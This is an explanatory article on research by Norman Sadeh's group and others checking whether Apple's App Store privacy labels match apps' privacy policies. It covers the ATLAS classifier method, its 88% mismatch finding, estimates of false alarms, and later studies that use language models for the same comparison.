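# Norman Sadeh's research on whether Apple's privacy labels match apps' privacy policies

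## Apple's privacy labels and why Sadeh's group set out to check them

A privacy label is a short, standard summary of the data that a mobile app collects. The app's developer fills it in, and Apple displays it on the app's App Store page, where iPhone owners can read it before installing the app. Since December 2020, Apple has required a label from any developer who submits a new app or an update. It also requires a link to the app's privacy policy, a longer legal text in which a company explains what data it collects and how it uses them.

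An app's privacy label and privacy policy describe the same app, so one would expect them to agree. *ATLAS*, a 2023 paper by Jain, Rodriguez and colleagues, including Norman Sadeh, described a program that compares the two automatically. It reported at least one possible mismatch in 88% of the apps compared. Sadeh, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, had worked on privacy notices for apps since at least 2013. The significance of the 88% figure depends partly on what Apple asks developers to declare, and Apple's definitions are narrower than most people would guess.

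### What a label contains

Developers create the label by filling in a form on Apple's App Store Connect website. *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels* (Li, Reiman and colleagues, 2022) describes two stages. First, the developer states whether the app collects data and, if it does, ticks the data types on a list. Then, for each ticked type, the developer states what the data are used for, whether they are linked to the user's identity, and whether they are used to track the user. A developer who overlooks a data type in the first stage never sees the later questions about it.

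Apple's list of data types had 32 entries when Sadeh's group built ATLAS. It has since grown to 35 in Apple's developer guide, *App privacy details on the App Store*, with entries such as Hands and Head for data about the user's movements. Some entries are defined exactly. Precise Location means a position at least as precise as a latitude and longitude with three decimal places, and anything less precise is Coarse Location. Other entries, such as Other Data Types, are catch-alls. Apple also lists six purposes for using data: third-party advertising, the developer's own advertising or marketing, analytics, product personalization, app functionality, and "other purposes".

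The developer's label must also cover data that other companies collect through the app. Many apps contain software development kits (SDKs), ready-made pieces of code from firms such as Google or Facebook that handle logins, advertising or usage statistics. Any data an SDK sends to its maker counts as collected by the app.

The answers determine which headings appear on the label:

| Heading | Meaning under Apple's definitions |
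|---|---|
| Data Used to Track You | The developer or a partner combines the data with data from other companies' apps, websites or offline properties, to target or measure advertising, or shares them with a data broker |
| Data Linked to You | The developer or a partner can tie the data to the user's identity through an account, a device or other details |
| Data Not Linked to You | The developer collects the data but strips out identifiers beforehand, or otherwise breaks the connection, and does not try to restore it |
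| Data Not Collected | The developer has declared that the app collects nothing |

If a developer has never filled in the form, the app shows "No Privacy Details Provided". This is different from "Data Not Collected", which means the developer has stated that the app collects no data.

Under Apple's definition, a developer "collects" data only when the app sends them off the device and the developer or a partner can access them for longer than it takes to serve the request in real time. An app that analyses photos on the phone without sending them anywhere does not collect them. If a server receives an IP address (the number that identifies a device's internet connection) and discards it after answering, the developer need not declare it. A developer who receives a precise location but immediately reduces its precision before storing it declares only Coarse Location. Developers also need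 not declare data that only Apple collects, for example through its own analytics service.

This can surprise users. One developer told Li and colleagues that a user had noticed the app receiving IP addresses although its label read Data Not Collected. The developer explained that the app did not store them, which made the label correct by Apple's rules, but still got a bad review. A label and a privacy policy can also differ without either being false, because a lawyer drafting the policy has no particular reason to use Apple's definition and may well list the IP address as collected.

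Apple also lets developers leave out some data that they do collect, but only if the data meet all of these conditions:

- Nobody uses the data for tracking.
- Nobody uses them for advertising, marketing or "other purposes".
- Collection is infrequent, optional for the user, and not part of what the app mainly does.
- The user enters the data in the app, can see clearly what the developer is collecting, sees their own name or account name on the form, and chooses to submit the data each time.

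An optional feedback form is the typical case. The data must meet all four criteria. Separate exceptions, each with further conditions, cover some data in regulated financial services and in health research that an ethics board has approved.

Because of these exclusions, an honest label can leave out some of the app's data. But Apple also requires the label to cover every version of the app's behaviour, so it lists Phone Number for everyone even if only paying users, or only users in one country, provide one.

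### Self-reporting, and what Apple checks

Apple makes developers responsible for keeping their answers accurate and up to date. When the labels launched, an Apple executive told the technology site Gadgets 360 that the company would rely on self-reporting, as it did for age ratings, and would contact a developer if it heard of an inaccuracy. The early labels carried fine print stating that Apple had not verified the information.

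In January 2021, less than two months after the labels launched, Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post found more than a dozen apps with misleading or plainly wrong labels, according to MacRumors' *More Than a Dozen Apps With 'Misleading or Flat-Out Inaccurate' Privacy Labels* (2021). A game called Satisfying Slime Simulator was labeled "No Data Collected", but it was sending the advertising identifier of Fowler's phone to companies including Facebook and Google. His spot check showed that false labels could get into the store, but it couldn't show how common they were.

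Apple told the Post that it conducts "routine and ongoing audits", a statement that also appears in PhoneArena's *Some iOS app developers appear to be posting misleading App Privacy Labels*. Li and colleagues found that a label goes live as soon as the developer submits it, so any such audit comes after publication. In July 2026, Apple's customer page *About privacy information on the App Store and the choices you have* still described the information as "self-reported by the developer" and mentioned no checks by Apple. It is unclear from the page whether the audits of 2021 continue or how many labels they reach.

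Apple has a practical reason for its restraint. In the 2022 paper *Helping Mobile Application Developers Create Accurate Privacy Labels*, Gardner, Feng and colleagues, including Sadeh, judged that nobody could yet automate the verification. An app's code may include parts that never run, and it does not show what happens to data after they reach a company's servers. Checking every app by hand would cost too much. A label's accuracy therefore depends largely on the developer's knowledge and diligence.

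### The work that led to ATLAS

Sadeh had helped propose a very similar label years before Apple introduced its own. Android phones at the time showed people which permissions an app requested only after they had picked the app. In *Privacy as Part of the App Decision-Making Process*, Kelley, Cranor and Sadeh (2013) put that information in a short "Privacy Facts" display that people saw while they were still choosing. They tested it in a laboratory study with 20 people and an online experiment with 366, and found that it helped people choose apps that requested fewer permissions. Jain and colleagues call Apple's version largely similar to the 2013 model. The experiments tested whether people would use such a display, but not whether thousands of developers would fill one in correctly.

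Sadeh's next step toward ATLAS was to check the accuracy of privacy policies, since labels did not yet exist. In *MAPS*, Zimmeck, Story and colleagues (2019) compared the code of 1,035,853 free Android apps with the apps' privacy policies. Their program extracted each app's code and searched it for calls to functions that fetch data such as a GPS position or a device identifier. It also checked that the app requested the permission each call required. To analyze the policies, they used classifiers, programs that learn from examples to sort texts into classes. The examples came from 350 policies in which legal experts had marked the relevant passages by hand.

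Zimmeck and colleagues recorded a "potential compliance issue" when an app's code performed a practice that no policy disclosed. They found a mean of 2.89 issues per app and a median of 3. The 49.1% of apps with no link to a policy averaged 2.50 issues, below the overall mean, so they did not raise the average. For every kind of data in the study, code from third parties, such as advertising networks, accounted for more issues than the developer's own code.

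The word "potential" is needed because MAPS detected that an app accessed data, which does not prove that the data left the phone. In a pilot with staff of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, MAPS flagged 60 practices in nine popular children's apps. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 47, found 10 to be false alarms and could not settle the other three. Even the confirmed practices were not yet violations of the children's privacy law, which would require evidence that data had left the device. Sadeh's group later used the same term for the mismatches in ATLAS, where it needs the same caution.

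After Apple introduced its labels, other researchers at Carnegie Mellon studied how developers handled them. In July and August 2021, Li and colleagues asked 12 iPhone developers to fill in a replica of Apple's form for an app they had built, then went through the answers with them. Nine of the 12 made errors. Eight of the apps already had a published label, and for six of these the developer's new label was inconsistent with the published one.

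Few of the mistakes looked like attempts to hide anything. Eight participants misunderstood "linked", usually by assuming that it covered only data that could identify a person on its own. The researchers showed seven developers an imaginary database with columns for user ID, phone number and date of last login, and asked which of these were linked to the user. All three are, because they are in the same row, but only two developers answered correctly. Eight participants also interpreted "tracking" too broadly, for instance as following someone's location, so they tended to report tracking that didn't meet Apple's definition.

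Six participants failed to report everything that third-party libraries in their apps did with data. Makers of common libraries had published guides to help developers report this, but none of the developers who used those libraries consulted the guides during the study or mentioned having done so before. Three participants left out data types that their own servers stored, including one who had started collecting users' contacts in a recent version and forgotten to update the label. Some participants also declared too much. Three declared data that never reached a server or that nobody stored, and three declared data that only Apple collected.

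ATLAS, which compares labels with privacy policies, would miss the two most common misunderstandings, about linking and tracking, because it checks only whether the developer declares each data type as collected. It could catch forgotten data types, unreported libraries and needless declarations. Twelve developers are too few to estimate how often any of these errors occur, and some said they had taken more care in the study than they would at work, so real labels may be worse.

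Sadeh similarly attributed inaccurate labels to confusing terms, little guidance and developers' lack of privacy expertise, according to SoS-VO's *New Tool Helps Mobile App Developers Create More Accurate iOS Privacy Labels*. Gardner and colleagues built the tool, Privacy Label Wiz. It scans an app's source code for known libraries and for the use of 11 iPhone permissions, such as access to location or contacts, and matches the permissions to Apple's data types. It then asks the developer about each data type in turn and accepts "not sure" as a provisional answer.

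The questions are needed because the scan can't show how long a server keeps the data, which determines whether the developer "collects" it under Apple's definition. The scan also failed to detect Firebase, a very common Google library, for two of the four developers who tried an early version. Two developers did correct their labels during the sessions, one by changing whether data was linked to users and the other by adding a data type. But an interviewer who knew about privacy was there to explain, so the corrections can't be attributed to the tool alone.

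Users also had trouble with the labels. For *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2022), again including Sadeh, interviewed 24 iPhone users early in 2022. Most had never noticed the labels, which Apple had introduced more than a year earlier. After examining two labels, most found them useful, but a majority wrongly believed that Apple had reviewed or verified the contents. About half assumed that a label covered all of an app's data collection, which Apple does not require. One of the two labels, for the restaurant chain Chipotle, listed names and email addresses under "Data Not Linked to You". The researchers thought this might be an error, and one participant said it felt like being lied to.

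So developers were making mistakes in labels that many readers took to be vetted. Wrong disclosures can also bring legal trouble under the Federal Trade Commission's rules against deceptive practices and under privacy laws in California and the European Union. These small studies could not establish how widespread the problem was across the store. ATLAS could look at this on a larger scale because labels and policies are both public, and a program can compare hundreds of thousands of them without access to any app's code. But neither document records what the app does, so a mismatch alone cannot show which of the two is wrong.

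Akshath Jain, David Rodriguez, Jose del Alamo and Norman Sadeh wrote *ATLAS*. They also wrote a comparison of apps that appear in both Apple's store and Google Play, where the label's counterpart is the Data Safety section. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2024), a larger study of Apple's labels and apps' privacy policies, is by a separate team: Mir Masood Ali, David Balash, Monica Kodwani, Chris Kanich and Adam Aviv.

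## How ATLAS compares policies with labels, and what it found

ATLAS, the Automated Privacy Label Analysis System, downloads apps' App Store listings and privacy policies. It uses the text of each policy to estimate which data types the app collects, then compares the estimates with the app's label.

### Collecting the apps

On 29 January 2023, Jain and colleagues copied Apple's public catalogue of the US App Store, which listed 918,293 apps. They took all 4,846 apps that Apple listed as popular, because a random sample would have missed many of the apps people have on their phones. They then added 350,000 others at random to represent the rest of the store. Some listings failed to load, which left 354,725 apps.

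Many of the policy links on these listings did not lead to a policy. To sort the pages, the researchers labeled 918 of them by hand and trained a simple classifier to recognize English-language privacy policies. On 106 test pages, it missed two real policies and made no other errors.

Only 40.3% of the apps linked directly to an English-language policy. Another 5.0% had dead links, and 54.7% linked to something else, such as a company's home page or an error page. ATLAS examined only the linked page and did not count policies that were one more click away or in another language, so the other 60% of apps did not necessarily lack a policy.

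Labels were more common, appearing on 62.5% of the apps. Many of the others had probably not been updated since Apple began requiring labels. ATLAS could compare the two documents only for the 105,131 apps (29.6%) that had both a label and a directly linked policy. The developers of these apps had at least provided both documents Apple requires, so they may have been more careful than average.

### Training on developers' own labels

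Before a program can compare a policy with a label, it has to turn the policy's prose into a list of data types. Researchers usually train a classifier for this on policies that experts have annotated, as Sadeh's group did for MAPS. For ATLAS, Jain and colleagues trained on developers' own labels instead of expert annotations, treating each label as a correct description of that developer's policy. If the label listed Email Address, they used the policy as an example of a text that discloses collecting email addresses. This gave them almost a hundred times as many training policies as earlier work used.

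ATLAS trains a classifier on privacy labels and then uses it to find errors in privacy labels. This can work if most labels are right and the errors are fairly random. The classifier then learns what developers with similarly worded policies usually declare, and it can flag a label that departs from that pattern. But if most developers make the same mistake, the classifier will learn the mistake as correct.

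Developers often use one privacy policy for several apps. By matching web addresses, the researchers found that 34.5% of the policies were duplicates, which left 68,863 distinct ones. When apps shared a policy, the researchers merged the apps' labels, reasoning that a shared policy has to cover all of its apps while each label describes only one. For example, if one game declared Coarse Location and another game with the same policy declared Purchase History, they counted the policy as disclosing both.

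The labels were also noisy. The researchers took 500 policies whose labels declared Name and 500 whose labels did not, and plotted them by their vocabulary. The two groups overlapped heavily. They took this as a sign that many labels were wrong, although it could also mean that vocabulary alone does not separate such policies well. To find examples with more trustworthy labels, they went through these steps for each data type:

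1. They grouped policies with similar wording into clusters.
2. Within each cluster, they counted how many labels declared the data type. If 20 labels declared it and five did not, the five were suspect, since their policies resembled the other 20. The cluster took the majority's answer if the majority was statistically significant. Otherwise they discarded the cluster.
3. They calculated the center of each remaining cluster and chose the examples nearest to the centers of clusters with the same answer. Half of the chosen examples had labels that declared the data type, and half had labels that did not.

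Each data type had 1,000 policies for training, 150 for choosing between models and 150 for the final test. The researchers trained 32 classifiers, one per data type. For each, they tried six kinds of model, from logistic regression, a basic statistical method, to large neural networks such as BERT and Longformer, and kept whichever did best. No kind of model was best for every data type, and logistic regression's results were often close to those of the neural networks.

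On the test policies the classifiers were right 91.3% of the time on average. Since half of the test examples for each data type were positive, guessing would have scored 50%. The average hides large differences between data types:

| Data type | Correct when the label omits it | Correct when the label declares it |
|---|---|---|
| Credit Info | 100% | 100% |
| Contacts | 100% | 99% |
| Name | 99% | 92% |
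| Precise Location | 96% | 99% |
| Device ID | 77% | 93% |
| Browsing History | 73% | 69% |
| Other Data Types | 77% | 63% |

"Correct" here means that the classifier agreed with the developer's label. The test examples also came from near the centers of clusters, where policies are more typical and labels are probably more accurate than in the App Store as a whole. Jain and colleagues do not report checking the classifiers against human readers of the policies, so the 91.3% does not measure how often a lawyer would agree with the classifiers.

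### What counts as a discrepancy

For any policy, each classifier gives a probability that the policy discloses the collection of its data type. Call this probability *p(d)* for data type *d*, and let *L* be the set of data types on the app's label. ATLAS records two kinds of discrepancy:

- **Incomplete policy:** *d* ∈ *L* and *p(d)* < 0.25. The label declares the data type, but the policy probably does not disclose it.
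- **Incomplete label:** *d* ∉ *L* and *p(d)* > 0.75. The policy probably discloses the data type, but the label omits it.

If the probability lies between the cutoffs, ATLAS treats the result as inconclusive and records nothing. The researchers added this rule because the classifiers' predictions were often uncertain. For Precise Location, the classifier gave many policies probabilities near 50%.

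Suppose that a recipe app called Larder declares three data types on its label: Email Address, Crash Data and Purchase History. ATLAS might produce these results for six of the 32 data types:

| Data type | On Larder's label? | *p(d)* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email Address | Yes | 0.96 | Agreement |
| Crash Data | Yes | 0.12 | Incomplete policy |
| Purchase History | Yes | 0.60 | Inconclusive |
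| Name | No | 0.91 | Incomplete label |
| Precise Location | No | 0.48 | Inconclusive |
| Health | No | 0.03 | Agreement |

If there are no discrepancies in the other 26 data types, Larder has two potential compliance issues. Its developer may have forgotten to declare Name, or the app may ask for a name only on an optional feedback form, in which case Apple's rules may allow the omission.

Larder's label lists three data types, so the app can have at most three incomplete-policy discrepancies but up to 29 incomplete-label discrepancies. Any app with a short label has many more opportunities for an incomplete label than for an incomplete policy, so one would expect more incomplete labels even if developers and lawyers were equally careless.

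### Results for 61,596 apps

Jain and colleagues removed the apps whose policies they had used to build the classifiers and ran the comparison on the remaining 61,596. They found at least one discrepancy in 88.0% of them, and most apps had several:

| Share of apps with | At least one | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete policies | 26.8% | 14.3% | 8.5% |
| Incomplete labels | 85.7% | 72.9% | 61.3% |
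| Discrepancies of either kind | 88.0% | 76.1% | 65.0% |

The average app had 5.32 discrepancies, of which 4.70 were incomplete labels and 0.62 were incomplete policies. Most discrepancies were therefore data types that policies appeared to disclose but labels left out. The researchers thought incomplete policies were more likely to indicate a real compliance problem, because lawyers tend to write policies broadly. By that standard, the 26.8% figure deserves at least as much attention as the headline 88.0%.

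The mismatch rates for a single data type cover separate groups of apps, so they cannot be added together. Among apps whose labels declared Name, 27.7% had policies that did not appear to disclose it. Among apps whose labels omitted Name, 42.9% had policies that appeared to disclose it.

Incomplete policies were especially common among apps that declare financial data. The rate was 62.4% for apps that declare Credit Info and 63.9% for those that declare Other Financial Info. The researchers noted that such omissions could violate the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a US law on how financial institutions handle customers' information.

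Popular apps averaged 5.15 discrepancies, slightly fewer than the 5.44 for other apps. The difference was statistically significant and came entirely from incomplete labels, which accounted for an average of 4.48 discrepancies in popular apps and 4.78 in the rest. The averages for incomplete policies were almost identical, at 0.67 and 0.66. Both are higher than the 0.62 reported for all apps together, which is impossible if the two groups make up that full set, and the paper does not explain this. A gap of 0.29 discrepancies is small, and a user could not safely assume that a popular app has a consistent label.

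App ratings were also almost unrelated to how incomplete an app's policy or label was. Apps with more incomplete policies had very slightly higher ratings (a correlation of 0.04), and apps with more incomplete labels had very slightly lower ones (−0.011). Both correlations were statistically significant, but with tens of thousands of apps, even a trivial correlation can reach significance. The larger one accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in ratings.

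### Proposed uses

Jain and colleagues suggested that developers use the classifiers to check their policies against their labels. This is probably the easiest use to defend, because a developer knows what the app does and can quickly dismiss a false alarm or correct whichever document is wrong.

The researchers also proposed that app stores and regulators use ATLAS to monitor trends and decide which apps to review. Because 88% of apps had discrepancies, a list of them would do little to narrow the search. A regulator would have to rank the apps, perhaps by the number of discrepancies or the sensitivity of the data, and might begin with those whose policies are incomplete. Someone would then have to examine the apps themselves. The researchers recommended that later work compare policies with tests of apps' code and behavior, and study how companies use data as well as what data apps collect.

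### From trained classifiers to language models

Jain and colleagues released their paper in May 2023, when general-purpose language models were just becoming a practical alternative to purpose-built classifiers. *SoK* (Pan, LaChance and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 290 papers on privacy documents, describes how researchers moved from traditional machine learning to models such as BERT, and more recently to large language models. Sadeh's group made the same move a year after ATLAS, when Rodriguez, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could extract data types from policies without training on annotated examples.

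This time the group could compare the model's answers with human ones, using 64 policies of Google Play apps in which experts had marked the collection and sharing of data. The researchers refined their instructions to the model on 33 of the policies and kept 31 for the test. Including the annotators' definitions and two worked examples improved the model's answers. When the researchers asked about one data type at a time, the model missed many more disclosures, apparently because it lost the broader context.

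GPT-4 Turbo achieved an F1 score of 0.935 on the 31 test policies and 0.930 on OPP-115, an older collection of 115 annotated website policies. F1 combines precision, the share of reported items that are correct, with recall, the share of true items that the model finds. These scores aren't directly comparable with ATLAS's 91.3%, because they measure agreement with human readers, whereas the ATLAS figure measures agreement with developers' labels. The policies and data types were also different.

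The language model was not clearly more accurate than conventional classifiers. Rodriguez and colleagues found an average F1 of 84.1% for the language model and 86% for the classifiers on nine specific data types, such as email addresses and device identifiers, after excluding a tenth that human annotators had coded wrongly. The language model's advantage was convenience, and by their estimate, using GPT-4 Turbo was cheaper than paying experts to annotate 100 policies for training unless there were more than about 81,500 policies to analyze. It was also less predictable. When the researchers repeated the same requests at different times, about one response in ten differed from the usual answer, even at the most deterministic temperature setting.

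By 2026 the gap in accuracy had widened in favor of language models, at least on some tasks. Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared six older tools with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they considered the state of the art in January 2026, in *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*. ATLAS was not among the six. The best language model scored an F1 of 94% at checking ten policies of popular apps for disclosures that European law requires, while AutoCompliance, an older tool, scored 48%.

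The task closest to ATLAS's was to list data types, recipients and purposes across the policies. GPT-5.2 scored 88.2% on this task, and PoliGraph, an older tool, scored 67.1%. PoliGraph found only about half of the items, but 98.2% of those it reported were correct, a higher precision than either language model's. PoliGraph could therefore be the better choice for a regulator who wants few false accusations.

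Aryal and colleagues also asked the models to reproduce the experts' annotations for ten of the OPP-115 policies. For passages about a company's own data collection, the best F1 was 74.5%, well below the older GPT-4 Turbo's score on OPP-115. The task was harder because the models had to label individual passages and their attributes, whereas Rodriguez and colleagues asked only whether a data type appeared anywhere in a policy. Scores for reading privacy policies are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the exact task.

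The experiments cost about $350 for ten policies, including many repeated runs. Older tools cost almost nothing per policy once installed, and their errors are easier to trace to a particular rule or component. The researchers recommended using language models for difficult passages and conventional programs for routine ones. *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, in which a small trained classifier finds the relevant passages and a language model extracts the details. When the system marked a passage as describing a company's own data collection, it was right 94% of the time, compared with 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

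Several groups have now used language models to make comparisons like ATLAS's on Google Play, checking privacy policies against Data Safety sections instead of Apple's labels. Silva and colleagues compared 3,400 game policies with the Data Safety section of the most downloaded game under each policy, and found discrepancies in about 53% of cases. For other apps the figure was about 61%.

Khatun and Bello (2026), in *Disclosure Divergence*, found more mismatches than ATLAS. They checked their language model against 100 policies they had annotated by hand, and it scored an F1 of 92.2% for data collection. In a sample of 6,051 apps, about 90% had a Data Safety section that omitted some category of collected data that the policy disclosed, compared with 85.7% for the equivalent figure in ATLAS. The reverse, a policy that omitted something in the Data Safety section, occurred in 64.8% of apps,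 compared with 26.8% in ATLAS.

A study of Spanish apps, *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026), reported lower rates of 52.4% for omissions from the Data Safety section and 25.4% for omissions from the policy. Its stricter matching of categories may partly explain the difference. For example, Google defines location more narrowly than many policies do, so the researchers did not count an omission when a policy mentioned location and the Data Safety section did not.

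## How far classifier error and broad policies explain the mismatches

ATLAS makes 32 judgements about every app, one for each data type, and any of them could be wrong. Jain and colleagues did not estimate how many of the discrepancies were false alarms, but ATLAS's average accuracy of 91.3% allows a rough estimate.

### False alarms from 32 classifiers

If each of the 32 classifiers were right 91.3% of the time, independently of the others, an app whose label and policy agreed completely would receive an average of 32 × (1 − 0.913) ≈ 2.8 false flags. Its chance of receiving none would be 0.913³², or about 5%. About 95% of consistent apps would therefore appear to have at least one discrepancy, more than the 88.0% that ATLAS found among real apps.

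| | If every flag were an error | ATLAS's result |
|---|---|---|
| Apps with at least one flag | 95% | 88.0% |
| Apps with at least two | 78% | 76.1% |
| Apps with at least three | 54% | 65.0% |
| Average flags per app | 2.8 | 5.32 |

Under these assumptions, the 88% figure is not evidence of real mismatches. The average is better evidence because it is nearly twice what classifier error alone would produce.

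These assumptions are crude. ATLAS's probability cutoffs must remove some errors, but the paper does not report how accurate the remaining judgements are. The errors are also probably not independent, because an oddly worded policy could mislead several classifiers at once. That would leave the average at 2.8 but concentrate the false flags in fewer apps.

The classifiers may be less accurate in the App Store than in the test, because the test policies came from near the centers of clusters. The results for financial data suggest that this matters. In the test, the Credit Info classifier's output matched all 75 labels that declared Credit Info. In the store, it classified the policy as incomplete for 62.4% of the apps that declared Credit Info. The researchers counted a mismatch between classifier and label as an error in the test but as a discrepancy in the store.

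Jain and colleagues chose typical policies to avoid wrong labels. If the selection had no other effect, most of the 62.4% are real omissions. But it also left out unusually worded policies, and a classifier that has seen few of these may miss what they disclose. People could largely settle how many of the omissions are real by reading a few hundred of the flagged policies.

The training data also made the classifiers more likely to flag omissions falsely. For each data type, half of the examples had labels that declared it, even if few apps in the store do. The classifier for Gameplay Content, the second least declared data type, misclassified about 8% of the test policies whose labels omitted it. Among 1,000 apps that do not collect gameplay content, that rate would produce about 80 false flags, which could easily outnumber the real omissions.

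Across all 32 data types, the error rate in the test results averages 10.8% when the label omits the data type and 6.6% when the label declares it. Before the cutoffs, an app whose label is correctly empty would therefore receive about 3.5 false flags, all for an incomplete label. Nearly half of these come from Other Usage Data, Performance Data, Browsing History, Device ID, Other Data Types and Coarse Location. The real apps averaged 4.70 incomplete-label discrepancies.

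### Why policies disclose more than labels

Because ATLAS learned from developers' labels, a flag means that a label is unusual for the kind of policy it accompanies. This causes a problem when apps share a policy. Suppose a developer has one policy for a chat app, which collects contacts, and a chess game, which does not. In training, ATLAS merges the two labels and learns that such a policy discloses contacts. When it later finds a similar policy attached to another chess game, it may flag that game's label as incomplete, although the game does not collect contacts. Merging only adds data types to a policy, so it makes ATLAS more likely to flag labels as incomplete.

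Even a perfect classifier would find many mismatches of this kind. Jain and colleagues pointed to broad drafting by lawyers and to policies that cover several apps and even websites. They also acknowledged that Apple makes some disclosures optional, which could inflate the count. They expected this effect to be limited because developers have little reason to declare more than they must, so the training labels would contain mostly required disclosures and the classifiers would learn to predict only those. This is only partly reassuring, since it may be unclear from a policy whether an email address comes from a required account or an optional feedback form.

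A policy that omits data declared on the label is a stronger warning sign than a label that omits data mentioned in the policy, because broad drafting cannot explain the policy's omission. The mismatch could still result from classifier error, as the Credit Info result shows, or from a developer declaring data that the app does not collect.

Silva and colleagues measured how much shared policies contribute to the mismatches on Google Play. On average, a game's Data Safety section declared only 23.75% of the data items that its policy listed as collected. When the researchers combined the Data Safety sections of all the games in their sample that shared a policy, the figure rose by 9.26 percentage points, to about 33%. For data shared with other companies, it rose by 6.63 points from 20.90%. Shared policies therefore explained a modest part of the gap. They might explain more if the sample,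 which covered only games with over a million downloads, had included the developers' smaller games and their websites.

### A second test of Apple's labels

If ATLAS found so many mismatches mainly because it was trained on labels, a system trained differently should find fewer. In *Honesty is the Best Policy*, Ali, Balash and colleagues (2024) compared the labels and policies of 474,669 iPhone apps using models trained on expert annotations that law students had made, passage by passage, for the OPP-115 collection.

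The system splits a policy into paragraphs and picks out those about data collection by the company or third parties. Other classifiers then determine whether each of these paragraphs affirms or denies collection, whether the data are identifiable, what kind of data they are and what the company uses them for. The system translates the answers into the terms used in Apple's labels. Three researchers worked out the translation independently and then agreed on a common version. For example, identifiable data become Data Linked to You, and data that third parties collect for advertising become Data Used to Track You.

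Ali and colleagues still found mismatches in 228,539 apps, or 48% of the sample, where the policy indicated that the app collected data linked to users but the label did not. When a label did declare linked data, the policy also indicated it in 88% of cases.

The most striking result concerns the 172,924 apps labeled Data Not Collected. The paper reports that 97% of them had policies that contradicted the label. Some percentages in its text do not match its tables. The text gives the share of policies that agreed as 0.03%, but 4,359 of 172,924 is 2.5%. It also states that 84% of these apps had policies describing linked data, while the table's count of 131,310 comes to 76%. Recalculated from the tables, the contradictions look like this:

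| What the policy describes | Apps labeled Data Not Collected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any data collection | 168,565 | 97.5% |
| Data linked to users | 131,310 | 75.9% |
| Contact information linked to users | 64,845 | 37.5% |
| Financial information linked to users | 25,044 | 14.5% |

The table's lower rows are more informative than the 97% figure. A policy may mention only data that Apple exempts from its labels, such as IP addresses that the developer discards immediately. That exemption is less likely to explain mismatches involving names and email addresses, although an optional contact form could account for some of them.

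The 97% figure is also less general than it looks. About 995,000 apps had labels in January 2024, but the researchers kept only those for which they could extract an English-language policy with a passage about data collection.

Some of the other large gaps are probably due in large part to how the researchers translated the policies into Apple's terms. The policies of 366,840 apps described collecting identifiable data for what Apple would call "other purposes", but only 17,487 of these apps declared this on their labels. The researchers counted mergers, legal requirements and unspecified purposes as "other purposes", so a routine clause about what happens to customer data if the company is sold could produce a mismatch.

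Browsing History has a similar problem. The models classified 212,121 apps' policies as disclosing it as linked to users, but only 658 of those apps declared it on their labels. Apple defines the category as browsing outside the app, while the researchers included any online activity that third parties collected, which might cover an advertising company's record of taps inside a game.

Two researchers checked 25 outputs for each of Apple's terms and found between 21 and 25 correct, including 23 for Data Linked to You. That is good accuracy for a single output, but a policy has many paragraphs, and one misread paragraph can change the result for the whole policy. The system also reads each paragraph separately, so if a company describes its data in one paragraph and says in another that it anonymizes them, the system may count the data as linked.

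The system can also miss disclosures in images, tables or the separate policies of advertising companies, so Ali and colleagues regarded their count of third-party collection as a lower bound. The policies used to train it came from websites rather than apps and predate current privacy laws.

Two of the paper's examples show that mismatches can have different causes. ChowNow provides ordering apps for 3,182 restaurants, all with the same policy and label. According to the label, none of the data is linked to users, but the policy describes customer accounts, card numbers and billing addresses. The company could hardly handle these anonymously, so the label is probably wrong. Subsplash supplies 8,015 church apps. Its policy states that it "may collect" names, addresses and card details, depending on the situation, while its label lists only usage and diagnostic data. The policy may cover situations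 that never arise in some of the apps. In both cases, the statistics count one company's decision thousands of times.

Templates could have a similar effect on a larger scale. Ali and colleagues compared the apps' policies sentence by sentence with 15 standard templates. They called a policy template-like if more than half of its sentences closely matched more than half of a template's, and 65% of the apps had such policies. A developer who copies a template without adapting it may list data that the app does not collect. But the labels of these apps were similar to those of the whole sample, and legal language is repetitive enough that some policies may resemble a template by coincidence. The finding makes templates a plausible source of mismatches but does not show how many they cause.

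The gap was especially large for paid apps. About 75% had policies that described linked data, but only 4% declared any on their labels. The researchers interpreted this as underreporting, but the gap could also occur if developers use the same policy for a free app with advertising and a paid app without it.

Ali and colleagues also thought that companies have different incentives for the two documents. A broad policy protects a company from legal trouble, while a long label may put off customers. They cited earlier work in which labels that disclosed sensitive data reduced demand for apps. If they are right, policies would tend to list too much and labels too little, and comparing the two would not show how much of the gap comes from each.

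The researchers did not mainly blame developers. They advised Apple to reconsider its categories and descriptions, give developers more guidance and feedback, and compare the policy with the label when it reviews a new app. Their system could serve as a first check, but it would flag nearly every Data Not Collected label, so Apple would do better to ask the developer about a mismatch than to reject the app because of it.

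These models learned from annotations, so their results cannot come from the circular training or merged labels that complicate ATLAS. These results make it much less likely that ATLAS's mismatches are mostly classifier error. Broad policies could still explain the mismatches, because both studies compared labels with privacy policies.

### How the counting rule changes the headline

A study can report the share of apps with at least one mismatch or the share of all comparisons that mismatch. The first number is nearly always much larger, and it grows with the number of data types compared. ATLAS flagged an average of 5.32 discrepancies in 32 comparisons per app, or only 16.6%.

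| Study | Store | Categories compared | Apps with at least one mismatch | Individual mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | App Store | 32 | 88.0% | 16.6% |
| Khatun and colleagues | Google Play | 14 | Over 90% | 33.1% |
| Silva and colleagues | Google Play | 23 | 53% of games | Not reported |
| *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* | Google Play (Spain) | 7 | 70.8% | Not reported |

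In *Disclosure Divergence*, Khatun and colleagues found that 33.1% of comparisons for data collection disagreed, twice ATLAS's rate, but the two studies' headline figures for apps with at least one mismatch are almost the same. If a third of comparisons disagreed and the disagreements were spread randomly over 14 categories, more than 99% of apps would have at least one.

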